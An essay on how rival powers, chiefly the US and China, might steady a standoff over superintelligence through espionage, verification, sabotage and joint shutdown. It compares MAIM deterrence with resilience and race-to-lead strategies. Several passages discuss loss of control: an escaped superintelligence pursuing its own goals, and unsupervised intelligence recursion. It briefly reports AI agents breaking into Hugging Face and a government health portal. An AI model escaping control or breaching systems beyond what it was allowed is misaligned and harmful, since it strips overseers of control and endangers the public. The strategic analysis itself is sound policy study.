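# Espionage, verification, sabotage and shutdown in a standoff between powers over advanced AI

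## The standoff and four ways to steady it

In a standoff over advanced AI, rival powers each hold back from an AI project that the other would not tolerate, either by choice or because the other side prevents it. The project is usually an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to, and people who study war and arms control have begun to ask what a government would do if it believed a foreign rival was about to succeed.

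Much of the debate responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Sabotage means disabling or degrading a project without its owner's consent, by covert, cyber or physical means. They also named espionage, verification and joint shutdown as ways to keep such a standoff steady. Whether these three methods and sabotage would steady the standoff or help turn it into a war depends partly on how companies build AI and partly on ideas that strategists worked out for nuclear weapons.

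### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is essentially a huge list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Before training, the model produces nonsense. A program trains it by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

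Each round of training is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that only specialised chips working in parallel can finish in a useful time. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The data centres that house the chips need cooling equipment and a large, steady supply of electricity. A project also needs researchers to find better training methods and engineers to keep a run going when chips fail.

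Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power, usually called compute, as the most reliable sign of what a project can achieve. In early 2025 they wrote that leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute, far more than on staff or data. They also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. But that figure describes past models, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will in the long run let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware. A state that watched only the big data centres would then miss those developers.

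For now, the physical parts of a project are few, large and hard to hide. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, and a large share of the advanced ones comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to fighting between China and the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellites would easily find an undeclared data centre. The model weights and research ideas are much harder to protect. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place but gets the product of the whole training run, which he can then use or alter without the developer's oversight. Researchers carry ideas in their heads, and at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of them are Chinese nationals. A rival can therefore strike the buildings most easily, but it would most like to steal the weights and ideas.

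### Why a rival's superintelligence looks like a threat either way

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes, whether or not the rival would keep control of the result. If the rival kept control, it might be able to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through, and the other side's nuclear deterrent would be worthless. If the rival lost control, the superintelligence would act on its own goals, and the resulting disaster would affect every other state, though none of them had a say in taking the risk.

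This is urgent because an intelligence recursion may become possible, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all that activity sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would fit into one year. A rival that started its own recursion a year late would then be a decade behind, measured at the old pace.

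In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon challenges the branch of the argument in which the rival keeps control. He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse such a complex strike in the real world, while the defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and find other ways to deliver its weapons. This is a strong objection, at least for AI that we can still reason about, and it should lower estimates of the value of winning the race. It has little bearing on the branch in which control fails, because an escaped system could do great harm without defeating anyone's submarines.

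The fear can have effects even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, a deterrence specialist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the technology than on the facts. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of it but also less inclined to start a war over it. They expect that to change if it became clear that the other side's leading systems were rapidly improving themselves.

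### The four instruments

In a single sentence near the end of its chapter on MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* lists four ways to make the regime more stable. It sorts them by whether a state gathers information or disables a project, and by whether it acts alone or with others, as the table below shows.

| | A state acts alone | Rivals act together |
|---|---|---|
| To learn about a project | Espionage: agents, hackers and satellites find out what the rival is building | Verification: each side lets the other check that it keeps to an agreed limit |
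| To disable a project | Sabotage: a state disables or degrades the rival's project without its consent | Joint shutdown: projects stop by a mechanism or procedure that the rivals agreed on in advance |

The columns separate methods that need a government's consent from those that don't. A government can refuse inspectors or decline to join a shutdown scheme, but other states can spy on it without its permission. The rows are linked because a state has to know where a project is and how it works before it can disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues present espionage as the step that identifies targets for sabotage. But a spy's map of a data centre can be used either to judge whether the site is dangerous or to attack it, and the owner cannot tell which purpose the map will serve.

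They also expect the left column to help bring about the right one, since the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But sabotage could just as well have the opposite effect, because a government that has just found foreign malware in its data centres will be unwilling to let inspectors in. Much of the disagreement over MAIM is about which effect is stronger.

### What "stable" means

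Strategists took the word "stability" from elementary physics, as Thomas Schelling recalls in his foreword to *Strategic Stability*, edited by Colby and Gerson (2013). A stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance, while an unstable one collapses. Applied to armed rivals, the word covers both crisis stability, the absence of incentives to strike first, and arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up one's forces. James Acton gives both definitions in that volume, as the narrowest of several meanings in use.

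The thinking behind them owes much to *Strategy and Arms Control*, which the economist Schelling published with Morton Halperin in 1961. The book opens with the concern that the weapons of the day might greatly favour whichever side started a war. When writers of the period said "stability", they usually meant crisis stability. The political scientist Jervis reconstructs their reasoning in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Two states both prefer peace, but each knows that whoever strikes first will come off much better, and each thinks war is probably coming. Attacking is then rational even for a peaceful state, because the alternative it sees is being attacked. Precautionary preparations make things worse, since the other side observes them and gets ready too.

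A measure can help one kind of stability and harm the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that when the worry is surprise attack, a treaty limiting each side's missiles can be safer with a higher limit. A low limit ends the build-up but can make a first strike more tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 50 missiles left after an attack to threaten a convincing retaliation, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides have 400 and one fires them all, the victim keeps about 200, four times what it needs. If a treaty has cut both sides to 80, the victim keeps only about 40, and the attacker may think it can get away with a first strike.

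Applied to AI, crisis stability would mean that neither side gains by attacking the other's data centres first, or by rushing to finish its own project before it is attacked. Arms-race stability would mean that neither side feels it must add chips because the other is adding them. A proposal for steadying the standoff might provide only one of these kinds of stability.

### Deterrence and the reasons for attacking

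Deterrence discourages an act by changing what the other side expects to result from it. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail, which is how a bank vault deters theft. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain, as a prison sentence does.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit. That was deterrence by punishment, since retaliation would not have saved the defender's cities but would have left the attacker with nothing worth winning. Sabotage of an AI project works mainly by denial, because the owner never gets the system it paid for. Punishment takes over only in the most extreme case, where Hendrycks and colleagues have states threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI. Unlike a threat to punish, which can deter even if it cannot stop the project,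 a threat to deny deters only to the extent that the sabotage would work.

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers how a state might deter attacks on its own AI projects. Denial means hardening, hiding and duplicating the projects. Punishment means retaliation, which is hard to threaten credibly when the attack is limited or when nobody can prove who did it. He adds reassurance and reward, which make leaving the rival alone look better than attacking. He notes that denial works only if an attack is burdensome to attempt, and some attacks on AI would burden the attacker very little. Denial also creates a problem for MAIM, because every step a state takes to protect its projects from sabotage weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain it.

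Strategists also distinguish attacks by motive. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that a state believes is imminent. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival isn't about to attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise was preventive. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which would also have been preventive. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words, but by these definitions the sabotage they describe is nearly always preventive.

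This creates a problem for anyone who borrows from the nuclear literature. Its central remedy was to protect each side's weapons from surprise attack, so that neither had to strike first out of fear. Jervis observes that the early arms controllers left out what states expect to happen if peace lasts. That omission may have been tolerable in 1960, but these expectations could be the most important factor in a standoff over AI. A government might feel quite safe from attack this year and still want to strike because it expects a peaceful decade to end with its rival in charge.

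### The rivals in late 2026

Nearly all of this literature focuses on the United States and China. Mueller, writing in September 2025, calls the United States the global leader in developing frontier models. He thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, follow quickly behind, and count on putting the technology to better use. Under that strategy, a preventive attack would be counterproductive for Beijing, and espionage would be the priority.

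In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to get there first. Washington talks as if there were a race, and President Trump insists that America leads China and everyone else. Yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the talk of a race takes hold.

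The American lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in missiles would be. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson, and even with that margin American officials worried about a surprise attack. There is no such count for AI. Rendall and colleagues describe existing measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about the size of the gap, or even about who is ahead. Espionage could also close much of the gap quickly.

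Three positions have emerged on how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to maintain a credible threat of sabotage to deter any power from trying to build superintelligence. Others would rely on reassurance, on projects and societies that can withstand an attack, and on keeping pace with the rival, so that neither side sees much to gain from striking. Barnett and Scher want governments first to build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to agree on a halt.

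## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

The case for deterrence starts from Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that a government that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would try to disable the rival's project, whatever its own strategists had advised beforehand. They call the resulting standoff the default because it needs no treaty, only governments that understand their position. Their proposals aim to keep sabotage, or the fear of it, from growing into a war. In an appendix to their paper, they deny that they advocate attacks. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview from the month the paper appeared, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might end up later, and that he didn't think Beijing was paying attention to the idea yet.

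### Why a government would hold back

Proponents argue that a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state. They expect rivals to disable the projects that could produce it, because those projects are easy to see and hard to protect. They conclude that a government that knows this has no reason to start such a project.

Much of the fear is about speed rather than any one weapon. Later in 2025, Hendrycks restated the argument with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They reason that states can tolerate most military disadvantages, but that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists would keep making breakthroughs before rivals could respond to the last one. They argue that promises of peaceful use would not help, since Russia would hardly stake its survival on an American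 assurance. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, too close for either to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

The same reasoning applies to every government. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt asked readers to imagine Beijing on the verge of a recursion before any American company. They wrote that Washington might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that it should expect the same from Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin if the Americans got there first. Russia has little chance of winning the race, so it would give up almost nothing by preventing anyone else from winning.

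*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more sceptical about how much a state would gain from advanced AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. A state that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. Superintelligence is by definition far more capable, so this doubt does not refute fears about it. But rivals would have to decide on sabotage before superintelligence existed, when the system they were targeting might be no more capable than the AGI that CNAS describes.

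Secrecy would not protect such a project. Satellites could detect it, and Hendrycks says in the interview by Frazier and colleagues that people would also notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all this soon would fall behind competitors that didn't. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an assessment that found the top American data centres vulnerable to both Chinese spying and relatively cheap sabotage. These findings show that a rival could do damage, but not that the damage would stop the project for long.

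Some critics doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that preparing for sabotage takes little foresight, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes. Until then, much of the world would see a state that disabled a foreign company's data centre as the aggressor.

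The weakest step in the argument is the claim that likely sabotage would lead governments to hold back. The threat of intervention might be enough by itself, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. But Rehman and colleagues point out that a government that halts its own project loses much the same thing as one whose rivals disable its project, so it may as well try. In a rough example with made-up values, if a project costs one unit and a monopoly on superintelligence would be worth twenty, trying is worthwhile on average unless rivals would stop the project at least nineteen times in twenty. If the prize were bigger, sabotage would have to be even more reliable to deter the attempt.

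A government that also fears losing control of what it builds would value the prize less. If it puts the chance of losing control at one half, and counts that loss as twenty units, as large as the gain, the prize is worth nothing on average, and the bid would be foolish even if no rival interfered. The threat of sabotage therefore works best on governments that already half believe superintelligence is too dangerous to build in a hurry, while a government confident of keeping control would be much harder to deter.

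Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that a state would press on at all costs, but they argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if one did. Rivals could tie their severest threats to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, which would push the project towards safer ones. The project would also have to divert resources from research to protection. And if its government fortified the site and refused all talks, rivals would have confirmation of its intentions before they took drastic action. The claim here is that sabotage would slow and steer the race, which is more modest than the original paper's claim that it would prevent the bid.

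### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses from mildest to most severe in an "escalation ladder". Espionage is at the bottom because it damages nothing. Hendrycks thinks that China hardly needs to expand its espionage, since American AI companies are already easy to spy on, but that the United States should get better at monitoring foreign programmes.

The next step is covert sabotage, which degrades the project while leaving its owner unsure whether anyone has interfered. A government that suspects a technical fault is under no public pressure to retaliate, so covert sabotage is the way of doing harm that carries the least diplomatic risk. An overt cyberattack gives up that advantage, but because the owner can see the disruption, it also serves as a warning. Hendrycks wants states to become good at cyberattacks on AI projects so that they never have to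 consider more severe measures.

Physical attacks destroy facilities by force and may kill people. The original paper considers them probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks calls them "pretty needless" in the interview. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, CNAS also puts missiles and bombs last among the options it discusses and describes them as the most dangerous. TechRadar mentions that Iranian missiles have already hit some Amazon data centres.

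Wider hostilities are the top rung of the escalation ladder. A state threatens things unrelated to AI, or begins to escalate along the older ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. By then the dispute over a data centre has become an ordinary crisis between great powers and can go wrong in the same ways.

The ladder has separate rungs so that the owner can stop between them. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a series of interventions that convey rising discomfort and a willingness to go further, and such a series takes time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion. If Abecassis is right, climbing the ladder in order would take too long, so a state would be tempted to start near the top.

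### Measures to keep the standoff steady

The Cold War superpowers learned that deterrence has to be maintained, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same will be true of MAIM. They want the powers to clarify the escalation ladder with each other. Each side should know how the other ranks the acts on it, and that the other is prepared to carry them out, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of a general war. Because this clarity would not deter extremists, they also want governments to stop AI chips from being smuggled to them.

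Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large data centres in remote places. They borrow the idea from the nuclear doctrine of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its weapons at the other's military bases and spared its cities. Hendrycks explains in the interview by Frazier and colleagues that the easiest way to disable a data centre may be to disable its power supply. If the same power plant also serves a city, the attack would cut power to homes and hospitals. An attack on a remote site with its own supply could be limited to the data centre. This also gives an attacker less reason to hold back, though Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a threat does not deter if nobody dares to carry it out.

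The proposal most at odds with ordinary security thinking is that states should agree not to harden their AI projects against each other. It follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down whatever missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, so both sides agreed to stay vulnerable. Similarly, a data centre that no rival could attack would let its owner pursue dominance without interference, and even a rumour of one could alarm other states.

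Hendrycks applies this to computer security too. He told his interviewer that the companies should not try to secure themselves against a superpower. He argued that doing so would take many years, that they would lose their Chinese researchers and probably much of their remaining workforce, and that rivals who could no longer see what they were doing would become more nervous. Yet the paper's second aim is to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. A company would therefore have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. That standard would be awkward to write into a contract and even harder to defend to shareholders after a theft.

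One weakness of the analogy with the treaty is that the treaty mainly kept populations exposed, whereas MAIM would expose the AI projects that rivals fear. The treaty left both sides free to protect their missiles in silos and submarines, as strategists had recommended to guard against surprise attack. An unfinished superintelligence can't be launched in a crisis as an exposed missile can, so its owner has less reason to panic, but the owner does have reason to hurry. The treaty's history shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable and keep to that agreement for three decades, but it also shows that such an agreement can end, as this one did when the United States withdrew in 2002.

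States would also have to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that rivals don't disable a data centre that only answers customers' questions. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over half of American federal agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without constant human direction, and that such agents already handle tasks in banking, telecommunications, health care and emergency response. If one building both supports these services and trains a frontier model, a rival cannot disable the training without hurting people who have no part in it. Separating the two would protect the public, but it would also make the dangerous site easier to identify.

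Inspection would help tell the two kinds of site apart. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't preparing an attack. They suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre from inside and report only whether the site complies, without revealing the owner's code. They mention joint off-switches once, as another way to stabilise the regime, but give no design for them.

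### Stopping a project instead of avenging an attack

Hendrycks says in the interview that he uses the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Both regimes rest on shared vulnerability, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is complete, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. The original paper was inconsistent about this, and its conclusion includes the phrase "retaliatory response". Hendrycks and Khoja are firmer, calling MAIM preemption and comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, although strategists would more often call such action preventive.

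The difference removes some of the standard objections. MAD requires forces that can survive a first strike and still hit back, and critics have asked what the equivalent is in MAIM. MAIM doesn't need one, because a state can sabotage a rival's project without being attacked first. The threat may also be easier to believe. Retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nothing, so an enemy may doubt that a leader would order it. Sabotage still benefits the saboteur, because it prevents the rival from completing its system. How much more believable this makes the threat depends on the retaliation the saboteur expects.

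In another respect, the comparison favours MAD. A successful nuclear threat is never carried out, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja allow for some early sabotage as a way to communicate when words have failed. A working MAIM regime might therefore include real attacks on data centres, each of which could cause a misunderstanding.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a victim need not know who attacked it for deterrence to work. Retaliation requires a culprit, but a government can be deterred from funding a project if it expects that someone will ruin it. This is correct for deterrence by denial, and it matters more as the number of capable rivals grows. The argument works less well when sabotage is meant as a message, because a government that doesn't know whether China, Russia or a bug made its training run fail cannot tell whose red line it has crossed or what it would have to stop doing.

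Other writers have drawn nearly the opposite proposal from nuclear strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such borrowings, compares MAIM with a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. This is much closer to MAD. It would allow rival AI powers to coexist by making their data centres too dangerous to attack, while MAIM relies on those data centres being vulnerable. The nuclear analogy alone is therefore not enough to show which kind of AI deterrence is better. That depends on whether the worst danger is an attack, which would favour Baum and colleagues' proposal, or a finished project, which would favour MAIM.

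### The danger of the race itself

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM mainly by arguing that critics blame it for dangers that come from racing to build superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold warns that nobody can observe a rival's progress well and that a sudden leap could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but say they would hold in any race, with or without a doctrine. Russia, for instance, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, the proper comparison is between sabotage with agreed steps of escalation and open channels of communication, and sabotage without them.

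This answers many objections, but it assumes that states would turn to sabotage anyway. If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that the United States and China are in such a race, a government that announced the doctrine and built the cyberweapons for it might create the contest that MAIM is supposed to manage. The defence also covers only the dangers of the race itself, not those that MAIM would add. MAIM would require states to leave their own projects exposed, for example, and critics maintain that open threats would make war more likely.

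Another dispute is over red lines. Some critics doubt that a rival could see one being crossed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this case. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, name the intelligence recursion as a usable line and argue that even a vague threat can deter.

### From sabotage to a supervised recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect deterrence by sabotage to last as long as nuclear deterrence. It only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. They think governments will be slow to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that exposure to sabotage would be one. A government that wants its data centres left alone can show what is in them. Wary rivals would also refuse to halt their own projects unless they could detect cheating and stop it. Inspection would then gradually replace espionage,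 and sabotage would remain in reserve as the means of enforcement.

The powers would still compete. In an interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks suggests they could do so in robotics, AI chips and drones without threatening each other's survival. He compares this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but neither sought a nuclear monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually let a recursion go ahead. It would run slowly under the supervision of several risk-averse states, which would negotiate in advance how to share the benefits. Hendrycks places this much later than the standoff itself. A leading power would give up the chance of a monopoly, which it could not expect to keep under MAIM anyway, and would gain a project that nobody wanted to sabotage. The trailing powers would get a share of something they could not have built.

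The permitted recursion would differ from the forbidden kind only in its pace and its supervisors, and a member state could copy the results into a faster project at home. The arrangement would therefore need closer inspection than a simple ban, at a time when AI was more capable than it is now. Supervision by several states would also do little to prevent loss of control unless they could halt the work as soon as any of them became alarmed.

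### Sabotage in the policy debate of 2026

By the summer of 2026, preventive action against AI projects had entered mainstream policy writing in Washington. In August, the think tank CNAS recommended that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they could keep China from building AGI. It also recommended that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

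The CNAS proposal resembles MAIM in its methods but not in its structure. CNAS considers what one state should do to another and doesn't ask the United States to leave its own data centres exposed in return. It also sets the trigger at AGI, a term that Hendrycks and Khoja think means too little to shape a rival's expectations. Chinese state media ignored these distinctions, and Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. Clarifying the escalation ladder would require the two governments to discuss it directly. CNAS notes that their leaders talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

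Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, would use coercive tools later, to enforce an agreement. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to push the two presidents into a direct deal to stop. Jeremie Harris thinks a formal treaty would fail because the Senate would have to ratify it. They want Washington to have its means of enforcement ready before that day, and he warns that no existing technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

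## The case for reassurance, resilience and keeping pace

Deterrence by sabotage requires states to stay ready to disable each other's AI projects. Other strategists want rival governments to give up that threat and promise to leave each other's AI alone, then make their projects and societies so hard to cripple that an attacker would gain little by breaking the promise. Michael Mazarr gives the fullest version of this proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on the geopolitics of AGI. He and Rehman had earlier criticised MAIM, which they thought could produce a hair-trigger balance of terror.

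### The four parts of Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single breakthrough would let one power dominate another. If he is right, the likelier danger is a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that does damage nobody ordered. Bombing Chinese data centres would not protect Americans from either. Early in 2026 he thought the first such events might come within months. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise that summer. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents fit his forecast, though they don't rule out a larger shift in power later.

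The plan starts with restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington could make this official doctrine. Mazarr admits the two trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats the pledge as a base for further steps. The two countries could cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use its new capabilities sparingly, so that other countries don't conclude it means to subjugate them.

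He also wants much better intelligence on AI, and expects it to become more important than intelligence on rival armed forces. Agencies would learn as much as they could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watch for systems that escape control, and trace attacks to whoever launched them. The hope is that a government able to follow its rival's progress has less reason to assume the worst.

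Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it keeps up, both in building models and in using them across society, because a state that fell decisively behind might do something desperate. He thinks the country is highly unlikely to surrender a significant lead to anyone.

Resilience is the central part of Mazarr's proposal. Owners of AI projects would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend their facilities, and keep spare capacity. Protecting society as a whole would involve far stronger cybersecurity, better-defended infrastructure, disaster recovery, public training, and preparations for running essential services when some systems are down. Mazarr also includes work on keeping AI aligned with human aims and under human control.

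Resilience makes the promise of restraint easier to believe. A government can break its word at any time, but its honesty matters less if an attack would fail anyway. Resilience fits less well with intelligence gathering, because each state is supposed to hide its own AI facilities while learning all it can about the other's. If both hide well, neither will learn much. Nuclear powers partly solved this problem by using satellites to count missile submarines in port, even though nobody could reliably find them at sea. A state could similarly declare how much compute it has without revealing what each site does, but its rival would need some way to check the figure.

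### Why hardening might steady the rivalry

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. In his account, the superpowers avoided direct war because each could still retaliate after a first strike. He concedes that both toyed with first-strike forces, but says their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack was futile. MAIM would instead make the threat of striking first a permanent policy. He therefore recommends the hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo.

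Dispersing a project over many sites can make it much harder to stop. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of disabling any one site, and so of stopping a project that occupies only one. If the owner spreads the project over ten sites and can carry on with any two of them, the attacker has to disable at least nine, and the chance of that is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. This assumes that each site survives or fails independently. A flaw in software that all ten sites run could disable them all at once, so dispersal protects much better against missiles than against malware. It is also expensive, since ten sites need ten power supplies and fast links between them, though the cost would be easier to accept if the rival's companies were paying it too.

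Protecting data centres deals only with attacks on a state's AI. Mazarr also worries about attacks a rival might carry out with its own superintelligence. To deter them, he wants each state to keep many different means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. Fearon's argument that even very advanced AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power supports this approach.

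The nuclear precedent applies less well to the data centres. A missile in a hardened silo will be about as dangerous next year as it is today, whereas a hardened data centre protects a project that keeps improving. Hardening would calm a government that fears a surprise attack, but a government with a preventive motive may attack its rival's sites before they become too well protected. The case for hardening therefore depends more on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress than on the history of nuclear weapons.

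Even if the forecast is right, Resilient Equilibrium would do little to slow the race. Both sides would keep investing, and each would tend to invest more than it needed to because neither can accurately measure the gap between them. In arms-control terms, the plan offers crisis stability without arms-race stability. The prospect of retaliation also cannot restrain an AI system that has escaped its owner. The plan relies on safety research and society's defences improving as fast as companies' AI systems to protect against that danger.

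### Safety in a durable lead

A related view, much closer to American policy, is that the best protection is to get well ahead of every rival and stay there. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the supplies they need. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly to oppose this idea, warning that rivals would respond with hostile countermeasures.

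In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also aimed at unchallenged technological dominance. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Amodei argued in September 2026 that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation with China, but he still wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power.

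Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, makes a more defensive argument. Timothy Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that he told CNBC "We must stay ahead" because AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to keep working at the frontier. An attacker with a weaker model would presumably find fewer flaws that the defender had not already fixed. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models, so a national lead does not protect a country from its own companies' mistakes.

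A lead may also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more leeway to approve discussions with Beijing. Bessent made the same argument when he announced plans for talks in May 2026, calling America "the undisputed leader in the world", as Semafor reported.

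Mazarr disagrees with this school about where the rival should end up. He writes of "staying even", which both powers can do at once, and he thinks each is safer when the other feels safe. If one power has a durable lead, the other is left with the kind of disadvantage that he expects to provoke desperate acts. Trump's remark, also in Frudd, that "whoever wins SI wins" is hard to reconcile with staying even. In practice it may be difficult to tell staying even from seeking a lead, because a government that only wants to keep up will want a margin for error, which its rival will notice.

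American chip policy shows how Beijing responds to attempts to preserve a lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. The new rules have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* also reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is said to be using Huawei's. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's Commerce Ministry called the restrictions an attempt to suppress the country's AI. The controls may well extend the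 American lead for now, but they also push China to build a chip supply that Washington could not cut off later.

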